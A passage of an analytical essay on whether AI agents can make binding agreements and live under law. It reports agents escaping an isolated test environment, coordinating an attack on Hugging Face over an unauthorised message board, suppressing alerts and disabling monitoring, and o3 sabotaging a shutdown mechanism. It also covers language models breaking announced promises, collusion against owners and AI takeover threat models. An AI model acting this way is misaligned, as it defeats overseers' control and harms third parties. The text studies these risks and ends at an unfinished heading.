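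This requires more verification than anything else on the list. Each agent has to be sure that the successor has the agreed goals and will keep them if it improves itself, and that the other agent hasn't hidden a way to take control of it or held anything back from the merger. An agent that secretly keeps a copy of itself and a few servers can return when its rival no longer exists. The handover is also dangerous, because whichever agent transfers its resources first is vulnerable to the other until the exchange is complete. They could divide the transfer into many small steps, but it might include something that can't be divided, such as the main switch.

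The mediator in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment resembles such a successor but is more limited. For example, it can commit to cooperating for both agents if both delegate to it, and to cheating for one agent if only that agent delegates, so that the other agent can't exploit the one that delegated. The players know the mediator's whole plan beforehand, and it stops operating after the game. A successor with its own power supply and years of decisions ahead of it would be much harder to check.

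An attacker can forge the evidence an agent uses to verify that another agent is its copy. This is a risk for agents trained from the same model, which might seem natural candidates for a merger or for a simpler kind of trust. In a 2026 blog post, the software writer Goedecke considers models whose copies regard themselves as one individual. He worries that an impostor could pose as another copy and persuade such a model that it already believed something.

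### The race to commit first

If agents had a reliable way to bind themselves, they could use it to make threats as well as promises. In the earlier example, the trading agent and the hospital's agent are evenly matched, and both would prefer any split of the prize between 40–60 and 60–40 to a war. Suppose the trading agent rewrites its own program so that it will fight unless it gets 59. After reading that program, the hospital's agent does best to accept 41.

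The hospital's agent can make the same calculation and commit itself to demanding 59. Better verification makes such a threat more effective, but if both agents commit before either has read the other's code, they are bound to a war that gives each 40 on average, when an even split would have given each 50. In this situation, called a commitment race, each agent has a reason to commit early, before it knows much about its rival, and a fast agent may do so before any human notices the dispute.

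A 59–41 split and an even split can both be program equilibria, so program equilibrium doesn't determine which one the agents will agree on. An agent might adopt a policy of never giving in to another agent's hasty commitments, but that policy is itself a commitment, and the two agents may disagree about whose came first or what counts as hasty.

Levine describes research by Oesterheld and Conitzer on how owners could change their agents' options and incentives without leaving any owner worse off, and without anyone having to predict how the agents will play. For instance, both owners might tell their agents to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to replace any war with a simulated one whose result both sides accept, so that nothing is destroyed. Each owner would still need to know that the other had given the instruction and that the loser would respect the simulated outcome.

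### What no contract foresees

Even perfectly enforced agreements have gaps, as the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued in a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute. She developed this argument for AI with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Nobody can write a complete contract that lists every relevant circumstance and what each party should do in it, although economists once hoped this was possible. As lawyers know, real contracts are therefore full of words such as "reasonable" and "best effort". The parties may then exploit whatever the contract leaves open.

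Designers who train an AI with rewards face the same difficulty. Hadfield gives the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, whose designer can't list everything that might be in the way. A human worker with an equally brief contract would walk around an obstacle without being told to, because people constantly imagine what others would think of them. If they misjudge it, the response can range from a raised eyebrow to prison. In Hadfield's account, human contracts work because they exist within this system of norms and third-party punishment.

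Suppose the rota gives the trading agent the night hours, and one night a storm cuts the grid's supply in half. The agents never specified whether they must share the shortage or the trading agent keeps its full allocation while the hospital's freezers warm up, so FairBot can't find the answer by searching for a proof. They could renegotiate, but the agent that does better under the literal wording has little reason to. They could name an arbitrator in advance, but then they need a judge after all. Hadfield thinks such a judge should justify a decision with reasons that fit the community's way of deciding, which is different from explaining the computation that produced it.

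Two papers from October 2026 suggest that language models are unreliable even on basic points that human contract law settled long ago. One such point is who can cancel a promise. If the hospital's agent has promised processor time to a clinic, the clinic can release the agent from that promise but a bystander can't. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) reports that smaller models kept promises even after the right party had released them, while larger models, and those that reason at length, dropped promises when anyone directly told them to. Nearly all the models also accepted a bystander's instruction to reinstate a promise. Giving an agent an explicit rule and a record of its promises largely fixed these errors, which is encouraging for simple gaps that somebody has anticipated.

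*Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent has no means to keep, for example because it was deployed without the necessary tool. These promises are broken as soon as the agent makes them, whatever it intends. A partner would therefore need to check an agent's abilities and permissions as well as its honesty.

### Do language models keep their word?

In *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) let simple agents that learn by trial and error vote for a Hobbesian sovereign, which then altered their rewards. The agents learned to cooperate. Because Long had written the sovereign into the game, the thesis shows what an enforcer can do but not how agents would get one.

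More recent experiments have no enforcer. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games with groups of three to five players. Each model saw every player's public promise, including one made in its own name, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their promises in 56.6% of cases. This is less bad than it sounds, because the experimenters had assigned the promises, breaking them carried no penalty, and some departures left the group no worse off. Most models didn't mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

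The same researchers then allowed models to make their own announcements. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, five agents at a time played ten rounds of each game. Before every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement, heard the others' announcements, and acted. The game made an enormous difference to how often the same model broke its word:

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
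|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

Where broken announcements were most common, more than 90% of them already appeared in the private plan. But the model wrote that plan on request, so the plan may not reveal what produced the action.

In one game, each agent chose how many fish to take from a shared lake, from none to five, and the lake collapsed if the total catch was too high. Llama 4 Maverick broke 10.2% of its announcements, its lowest rate in any game, while Claude Opus 4.6 broke 95% at the start and 41% by the end. These rates measure how often agents acted differently from what they had announced, not how often they overfished. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements, regularly saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one,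 and they got nearly the best result possible for the group. GPT-5.2 agents broke theirs about as often, but they all ordered the expensive meal and did worse.

Mixed groups of models are the more worrying case for a world with many developers. Shi and colleagues found that some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as idle talk. The resulting differences in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. On the grid, the hospital's agent and the trading agent might each believe it had dealt normally with the other.

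Games like these can show how particular models understand a promise and how much their conduct depends on the rules, but they are poor evidence about very powerful agents. The models choose from a short list of moves with known payoffs, and can't copy themselves, rewrite their instructions or break into the computer that keeps score. They have also probably read a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma in training. A future agent might keep every agreement in such a test because it understands the test, but it would face a very different choice if it could disable the enforcer. Better performance on CoopEval would still be useful, but chiefly for agents that have to follow the rules they are given.

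### When agreement is collusion

These experiments measure payoffs only for the players. If two agents running power stations learn to trust each other, they may also learn to withhold electricity to raise its price. They would score well for cooperating, even though residents would pay more. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tended to cooperate in two competitive games when their prompts covered several rounds and the game allowed joint gains. It also notes that earlier studies of some markets found prices above the competitive level, and that companies are starting to use such agents to manage generators, batteries and large buildings in electricity markets.

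An agreement among AI agents amounts to collusion when the agents gain by harming people who have no say in it, or when it defeats the instructions of the agents' owners. A peace treaty that spares a city from blackouts is therefore different from a secret deal to hide faults from the city's inspectors, though the agents may enforce both the same way. A merger is harder to classify because it may end a dangerous rivalry, but it also removes one of the rivals that humans might have relied on to restrain the other.

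Levine warns that agents that can read each other's code could collude against their human principals in ways humans can neither match nor detect. Humans also can't join FairBot's agreements on equal terms. Nobody can supply a person's source code, so FairBot would find no proof that the person will cooperate, and would cheat.

AI agents have already worked together against human wishes. Levine recounts that in July 2026, hundreds of agents took up another agent's goal of hacking the AI company Hugging Face. Goedecke quotes one agent's private reasoning during an OpenAI incident in which agents under evaluation coordinated a hack of another company. The agent noted that helping a peer would not directly benefit its own task, but might free the peer to find a route that all of them could use. Goedecke concludes that the agents bargained for their own ends and had no general loyalty to each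 other. They also suspected that an impostor was posting on their shared message board. A few lines of reasoning can't establish the motives of hundreds of agents, but agents evidently don't need deep mutual trust or a binding contract to do damage together.

Developers mostly test their agents alone. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva pointed out that no framework required or enabled laboratories to test how their agents interact with those of other laboratories. They proposed neutral test environments and norms for how agents behave towards each other. For markets where agents bargain over creative work, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) recommends combining legal rules with technical protocols and an institution that monitors for collusion.

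Open programs could help such an institution because, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner point out, regulators can read them too. But a regulator can inspect only the deals made through those programs. Two FairBots cooperate without exchanging any messages, so agents that understood each other well enough might also cooperate without leaving an agreement for anyone to find.

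## Would a legal order kept by AI agents protect humans?

Suppose the agents on the grid leave each other's processors alone, pay their debts and punish any agent that steals from another. The residents still own the land under the data centres, shares in the grid company and some savings. But the agents now do nearly all the useful work, and together they could take everything the residents have. A ban on theft between agents would not necessarily cover theft from humans.

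A legal order kept by AI agents would protect human property if three premises are true. First, the agents need secure property to deal with each other. Second, they hold it under the same legal system as humans. Third, if they seized what humans own, every other owner in that system would feel less safe, and the agents would lose more from this than they gained from the seizure. Humans would then keep their property even if the agents cared nothing about them and had no use for their labour.

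### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote it after a workshop where most people thought it very important that future robots have the right values. Hanson compared choosing robots to choosing a country to live in. Most emigrants would look for a country where they could sell their skills, buy good things cheaply and not fear for their lives or belongings, rather than judge it by its answers to a survey of values. Once robots are vastly more capable than humans, he argued, the choice is more like choosing a country to retire to, because pensioners have few skills to sell and mainly need the inhabitants to respect their savings. Hanson thought that if robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, human savings should buy a comfortable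 place in a very rich world.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI that wanted humans to get what they want would be far better for them than one that only traded with them. But such values may be hard to secure. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AIs, and every system those AIs built, would keep certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson answers that this would require very strict controls on later generations. He thinks enforcing contracts in which each older generation pays younger ones to preserve particular loyalties would be easier and safer.

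Hanson's proposal depends on humans and robots sharing one law, but he gave little reason to expect that they would. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers one. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until another coalition replaces it. Law ends this cycle when a majority of agents, weighted by power, commit in advance to defending anyone who is attacked. An agent that wants to rob humans must then secretly recruit a majority, and everyone it approaches has reason to report the plot, since others may punish them for keeping quiet. If the plot succeeds, the winners are left in a smaller group with a precedent for robbing minorities, and some of them may be robbed next.

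Neither obstacle depends on the agents being kind. The post concedes that empathy may explain part of the stability of human law, and that plotting is easier when power is concentrated. Three agents as strong together as everyone else could organise a takeover more easily than millions could.

### The fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi builds his argument on this fear. He would let AIs with lasting goals earn wages, own property and make contracts. Salib and Goldstein propose similar rights, but their proposal relies on AIs wanting to trade for human labour. Assadi's version is meant to work even when humans produce nothing and live on the income from what they own. An AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money to buy them, and would weigh that option against the risks of a revolt.

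Assadi's main example is Alaska, where people own property worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. He also points to Russia after the revolution, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, and the Bolsheviks threatened nearly every owner. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a majority robs one clearly defined group and leaves everyone else alone.

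How much fear does the argument need? Suppose humans own 5% of all wealth, and the agents could seize it at no cost and share it out in proportion to what each already has. Each agent's wealth would grow by a factor of 100/95. If the seizure also gave each agent a probability q of later losing everything, it would be worse off on average whenever

(1 − q) × 100/95 < 1,

which means whenever q is above 5%. In general, the seizure stops paying once q exceeds the share of wealth that humans own. Humans with a small share would therefore need only a little fear to protect them, and lost trade and investment would protect them further. But if a seizure created no fear at all and did no other damage, even 1% would be worth taking.

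In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan (2026) suggested that the agents could withdraw protection only from those who produce nothing, so that an agent with useful work would feel safe. Assadi replied that better agents will eventually make today's useful agent obsolete. It would then own property and do no work, just like the humans, so it has an interest in a norm that protects those who produce nothing.

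Filan then considered a top group of agents that would never become obsolete. Assadi thinks they would still hesitate, because weaker agents might fear for themselves and refuse to work for the same wages. But the top agents might destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured hardware, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi answered that the weaker agents could wreck the hardware first. Small models may also remain the cheapest way to do simple tasks, and the winners would then have to rebuild them.

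Even if a seizure is rarely worthwhile, a single one may start a chain reaction. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody. With 200 such agents acting independently, the chance that at least one would do it is about 63%. The others would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought agents might police each other to protect the system.

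He also argues that property rights would affect which AIs companies build. If an AI can demand wages, a company recovers its training costs only if the AI chooses to pay them back, so the company gains directly from aligning it. By contrast, a revolt by AIs without rights would harm everybody, and the company that caused it would suffer only part of the harm. Filan suspected that this was in effect a proposal to pause AI development, since companies might not build what they could not own. Assadi partly agreed and described his proposal as a pause that takes effect only if alignment is hard. As a compromise, he suggested giving developers a fixed share of their AIs' earnings.

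Assadi doesn't claim that any of this would restrain a single AI that rapidly outgrew all the others. He guesses that the chance of human extinction or enslavement is roughly 5–10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

### Where the agents might draw the line

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to this kind of argument in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that there will be many competing AIs, but argue that humans would be unsafe even if there were. Two AIs can agree to respect each other's belongings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Similarly, someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer would steal from his neighbours. On this view, q in the calculation above stays close to zero.

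Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs able to inspect each other's minds would not need to judge how a partner will behave by whether it has stolen from humans. They compare human ownership of an AI economy to a city whose laws put mice in charge. Nobody could predict when the mice would lose power, but it would be reasonable to predict that they would.

Assadi thinks people don't trade with animals because animals can't understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can understand property and contracts, even if AIs will also use arrangements that humans can't follow. A man selling ice cream on a beach may not understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon doesn't rob him. But if it did, it would face courts and police it doesn't control. The example shows that a shared legal order can protect unsophisticated people when others enforce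 it, but whether AI agents would enforce one on humans' behalf is still in dispute.

Filan raised the comparison with animals, noting that people kill pigs even though pigs seem to understand not wanting to die. Assadi replied that animals don't observe a rule against killing either. He added that most people have never expected a more powerful species to judge them by how they treat animals, whereas AIs will know that later AIs are coming. Filan pointed out that people who work on AI risk do expect more powerful successors, and most of them still aren't vegetarian. Their habits suggest that beings can expect to become the weaker party without becoming kinder to weaker beings, though they can't establish what an AI would do.

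A rule might dispossess humans without mentioning them. Suppose the agents on the grid decide that anyone whose title to land is challenged must answer within a hundredth of a second or lose it. Every agent in use could comply, including the older and weaker ones, but no human resident could. An agent worried about losing its own property next would have little reason to fear this rule.

The blog Bayesian Investor takes a position between the two camps. It expects AIs to cooperate better with each other than with humans, partly because they will communicate faster and in richer forms than words. People feed their cats and pay for their medical care, but also coordinate to have them neutered, a decision the cats can't influence. The Amish, a religious community that keeps apart from modern society, thrive in North America but could not preserve their culture in Europe. Humans might similarly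 live in comfort but have no influence over decisions such as how much waste heat the AIs' computers may release.

### Indian princes and the Cherokees

Both sides appeal to history. Assadi says conquerors seldom take everything, and notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. Hyderabad's rulers lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. But the United States drove the Cherokees out of Georgia in the 1830s. The Cherokees had adopted modern farming and a government similar to the American one, and they had treaties with the federal government. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but Georgia still gave the land to its own citizens by lottery. A white farmer who drew a plot could sue a neighbour who trespassed on it, so strict property law protected the settlers from one another while the Cherokees were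 dispossessed.

In both cases the powerful could easily tell the two groups apart, so a visible difference alone doesn't lead to expropriation. The Indian princes were more useful than the Cherokees, because a small number of British officials governed a vast population and local rulers made that cheaper. Assadi gives a similar reason for Spain's decision to turn the Aztec royal family into Spanish nobles. The settlers in Georgia wanted the Cherokees' land and could farm it without them. The princes also had more power to retaliate. The British promised to respect their rights after the Indian rebellion of 1857, while the Cherokees were too few to pose a comparable threat. The comparison therefore can't show whether usefulness or the power to retaliate protected the princes.

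The removal of the Cherokees created fear mainly among Native Americans. Assadi argues that it was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes had less reason to trust American treaties and the wars against them became more costly. But white landowners had little reason to think they would be next, and the families who received Cherokee land did not bear most of the cost of those wars. The case therefore fits Yudkowsky and Soares's account better than Assadi's.

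Assadi blames racism and a lack of police to keep settlers out, and expects calculating AIs to choose better. But the Cherokees would still have lost most of their land under the policy he considers economically rational. President Thomas Jefferson wanted the tribes to adopt modern farming, after which, on Assadi's rough estimate, they would have needed perhaps a tenth of their land. The government would have acquired the rest through what Assadi calls semi-coerced sales. An AI that followed Jefferson's example might leave humans alive, with secure property rights but very little property.

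Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case in which total expropriation benefited the expropriators. British colonists killed many of the inhabitants and moved the survivors to a penal colony. The two sides had no common legal system, and the colonists found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. He concludes that AIs should join the human legal system while the gap in ability between them and humans is still small. That seems sensible, but the Cherokees lost their land despite having treaties and a favourable ruling from the US Supreme Court.

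Humans facing much more capable AIs would not be useful in the way the princes were, and the line between the two groups would be unusually clear. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore recommends blurring that line. It would be harder to say where the law should stop if there were many kinds of AI, mixtures of human and machine, and trade and friendship between the groups. Separate legal codes for humans and AIs would make the line much easier to draw. Assadi adds that denying AIs all rights would also draw the line, by giving them a shared grievance against humans.

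### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Humans could also lose the benefit of the law without anyone breaking it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states and economies serve people partly because they can't function without them. People visibly control these institutions through voting and consumer choice, but the need for human work may matter more. If AI removes that need, institutions may gradually stop serving people while keeping their outward form.

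A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them educated and productive. If most of its money came from AI companies, it would resemble a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking much of anyone else. Governments also need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders and may withdraw their support if the government mistreats the population they come from. Automated forces would weaken both limits, and better surveillance might let a government stop protests before they grew. AIs might also draft laws, interpret them and decide cases, until citizens could not understand their own rights without an AI's help. All of this could happen without any AI seeking power or disobeying its instructions.

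In the milder result, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might live well, perhaps better than now, but have less and less influence over what happens. Hanson's pensioner might accept that, since he wanted only a comfortable place. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss even if living standards don't fall, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends.

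In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. For instance, the agents might outbid households for electricity. If a household's income doubles while the price of electricity rises tenfold, the household can afford only a fifth as much electricity as before, even though nobody has stolen from it or broken a contract. Residents who own power stations or land would gain from the higher prices. Those who live on wages would be in the greatest danger, and wages have made up about 60% of American national income for more than a century.

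Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. They also doubt that states, markets and culture will keep each other in check. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, so a loss of human influence in one area can spread to the others.

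### Could people keep their influence?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. AI development still relies on human engineers, investors and governments, so if disempowerment disrupted their work early enough, progress might stall before machines could replace them. A stall would give people time to respond, but the disruption could itself be very harmful.

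The comparison with oil states also has limits. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can survive a large change in where a government's money comes from. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them as workers, soldiers and police. Its example doesn't show whether institutions would survive if all of those needs disappeared together.

Pensioners in democracies may be a more hopeful example. Most of them no longer work, but they vote, and governments continue to pay their pensions. This resembles Assadi's argument, since younger voters expect to be old one day and so have reason to protect pensions. That reason would be weaker for AIs, which may expect to become obsolete but will not expect to become human. They might support pensions only for old AIs.

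Well-aligned AIs could help people resist by explaining new laws, detecting when people are losing influence and making it easier to organise. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough. Even if each AI followed its instructions faithfully, competition might push companies and governments to hand over more decisions, because those that refused would fall behind. Voters can still change some of the rules that affect whether this happens. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AIs make, so that people can see the change while they can still respond. They also say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

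## Can courts and police hold an agent that can be copied and rewritten?

A law that protects residents from the agents on the grid does little good unless somebody can enforce it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, showed how hard enforcement may be. Experimental agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to a California state complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

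OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the breach in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scoring them, more than to steal the answers.

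To hold anyone responsible for such an attack, a legal system has to find out which agents acted and decide whose act it legally was. It then has to reach a judgment soon enough to matter and impose a sanction that makes the next attack less likely.

### Which agent did it?

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI took until 20 July to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. This was a fairly easy case because one company ran all the agents and investigators could read the agents' messages to each other.

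Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a harder case in *How to Count AIs*. In 2030 a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The cheap agents no longer exist, the others insist they stayed within their instructions, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

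A court would first need what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity, a link from each AI's act to the human or company behind it. Some legal scholars think this is all the law needs. Jack Balkin, for instance, has argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when a machine causes harm. Arbel and colleagues reply that if a Wal-Mart worker went on a murderous rampage, it would be absurd if the law could punish only Wal-Mart, which can't watch every worker at every moment, and not the worker, who can prevent the crime by not committing it. They argue that AI agents also make decisions that no human reviews, so the law needs a way to penalise the agents as well as their owners.

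To deter AIs, the law needs thick identity, which means sorting them into lasting units that each have coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate why with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does wrong. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so a court has to tell them apart. But if each twin is content as long as either succeeds, Anna will willingly confess to Betty's crimes while Betty keeps committing them. The court then has to treat the twins as one and punish both.

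Copies of an AI could be like either pair. Suppose the trading agent runs twenty copies, and one of them sabotages the hospital's cooling system. If all twenty care only about the firm's total profit, punishing only the saboteur lets the other nineteen benefit from the sabotage. If each copy cares only about its own results, punishing all twenty mostly punishes copies that did nothing.

There is a little evidence about how current models regard their copies. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, every model that had already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. The evidence is weak because the warning that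 a model would never run again might have changed its behaviour in other ways.

Copying is only one difficulty. Models from different companies can work together so closely that they behave as one agent. An agent can also receive new training, instructions and memories until nothing remains of the original, and no theory of personal identity establishes when it became a different agent. Some agents exist for only a few seconds. Because researchers must infer a model's goals from its behaviour, they may mistake two agents with different goals for one.

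### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, instead of trying to solve these puzzles. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to put their names on a public register.

The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which the manager uses to issue limited permissions to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to inspect the network settings, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with these copies can check their permissions against the register in a fraction of a second. Whatever an AI does with a valid permission counts as the company's act, even if the AI exceeded its instructions. If something goes wrong, investigators can trace the permissions back to the company and its owners.

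This provides thin identity directly. Thick identity is supposed to develop from self-interest. All AIs need computing power and money, whatever their goals, and an A-corp's manager could lose both by giving broad permissions to an AI with different aims. In one example, two copies of Claude have instructions to book flights, one to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. The Istanbul copy, which holds the company's key, might let the other compare taxi prices but would be foolish to let it spend freely. Companies whose managers misjudge this will run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals, so a fine can influence them even if nobody knows how many AIs are inside.

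They expect market pressure to persuade many, but not all, owners to register. A pedestrian can't check an AI-driven car's credentials before being hit by it, and a money launderer has reason not to check credentials at all. They would eventually require every AI that takes significant public actions to work through an A-corp, and require businesses to verify this, much as banks must verify their customers.

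The plan's main weakness is that an agent doesn't need anyone's permission to break into a server. A bank would refuse a payment without a valid key, but an agent that breaks in shows no key, so there may be nothing to trace. The agents that attacked Hugging Face owned nothing and ran on OpenAI's computers. Registration might have made such an attack harder to profit from, but it would not have stopped one whose purpose was to learn about a test. Arbel and colleagues argue that stolen copies of a model would struggle to buy computing power without a registered company, but that would hold them back only if they couldn't steal it.

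They also consider whether an A-corp would help a misaligned agent, which could behave well until it had enough money to stop. They reply that the agent would gather those resources anyway, and that a court could at least see and confiscate what a registered company owned. They add that other A-corps that profit from the legal order would have reason to oppose a rogue. This last point depends on the same disputed assumption as the case for shared property rights, that agents would treat an attack on humans as a threat to themselves. Selection also favours coherent and profitable companies, which may not be law-abiding.

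### Whose act is it?

For now, a human or a company is held responsible under the law, not an AI agent. Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI agents lack legal personhood, the status of being able to hold rights and duties in law, and so can't bring cases of their own. Some American states have legislated against AI personhood. Idaho banned it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. An A-corp might be compatible with such bans, because the legal person would be the company, not the software. But Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human, so a legislature would probably have to create the new form. Wyoming and Tennessee have come closest, with statutes for organisations governed by an algorithm.

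Agents can already make contracts for other people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every American state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no human knew about it or reviewed the terms. A federal statute from 2000 also accepts such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. In 2024 the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracting for countries that want similar rules. Under rules like these, the rota would bind the hospital group and the investment firm. The fourth agent on the grid has no owner, so its promises might not bind anyone.

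Courts have been reluctant to let owners blame the software when an agent causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from 2024. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and an American federal court let a claim proceed that a company selling AI for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. Since January 2026, a Californian statute has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider the product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

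Criminal law is harder to adapt, because most serious offences require a guilty mind. Kolt describes two ways to adapt it. Legislators could redefine intent and reasonable care for machines, or they could adopt a test of whether an agent's conduct would have been a crime if a human had done it. California and New York already use the second test in their laws on advanced AI models, for conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. But those laws place duties on developers, so they don't settle whether an agent itself can be guilty.

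Existing company law would also help with agents that change. A company still owes its debts after all its staff have left. If a registered company were bound by an agent's promises, a court could enforce them even after the agent had been completely retrained, without deciding whether it was still the same agent. When two companies merge, the surviving company normally takes on the debts of both. If an agent moved its money to a copy to escape a judgment, a court could reverse the transfer under the rules it already applies to people.

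These rules deal well with money, but not with evidence. A developer that retrains an agent after an accident may overwrite the only version that could show why it acted. Courts could order developers to keep the old version and its records, but the records would help only if they were reliable. The Associated Press reported in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI had disclosed in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

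### Judgments at machine speed

A civil case can take years, while the agents on the grid may trade processor time thousands of times a second. The agents' speed and numbers also create wrongs that no existing rule covers. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which Kolt co-wrote, gives the example of many agents learning to get around rules against manipulating financial markets, because those rules were written for human traders. Each agent's trades might be harmless and lawful on their own.

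Kolt expects AI agents to take part in the legal system in every role. They are already subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or don't. In his example, a founder lets agents run a start-up's market research, design and fundraising unsupervised. One may breach a website's terms while collecting data, another may copy a patented design, and a third may mislead investors. Kolt also expects agents to become consumers of law, using contracts and courts to pursue their goals. An agent can't sue in its own name, but it might hire a human to sue for it, and websites already let AI agents hire people.

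Finally, Kolt expects agents to make and enforce law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, and some American federal judges have used it to research cases and draft opinions. AI could help courts keep pace, though an agent that helped to write the rules or decide the cases might favour agents like itself. AI enforcers could also detect far more breaches than human officials can, and Kolt worries that they might detect nearly all of them. If a government could punish every minor offence, people could no longer resist an unjust law by disobeying it, and whoever controlled the enforcers would have unprecedented power.

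One objection to Kolt's picture is that law has dealt for centuries with corporations and governments, which can also outspend and outlast any individual and help write the laws that bind them. Kolt accepts the parallel but considers the record mixed at best. Corporations have also had to act through people who can refuse, leak or testify, and a corporation run entirely by AIs would not have to.

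Blycha and colleagues would rather check an agent's action before it happens than judge it afterwards. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone had the authority to give it that permission. They call this the legal attribution gap. Under their design, an independent register records each AI system as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. The agent isn't a legal person, nor does it run one as the AIs in an A-corp do.

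Each registered system carries contracts written so that software can apply them. When the agent is about to act, the software checks the action against the agent's contracts and current legislation and court decisions. If the trading agent tried to take processor hours that the rota gave to the hospital, the software could block the attempt before the hospital lost anything. It would also record the attempt, and the responsible person could withdraw all of the agent's authority.

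This design would suit precise rules, such as a spending limit or a list of permitted hours. Vague terms such as "reasonable care" would still need a judge, and a language model that applied them in a millisecond would in effect be a judge. The design also can't restrain agents that never join it. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and outside participants among its limits, and they warn that unregistered agents able to copy themselves could help to destabilise economies. They leave practical testing as an open question, so there is no evidence yet that the system would work at scale.

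### Fines that an agent can't pay

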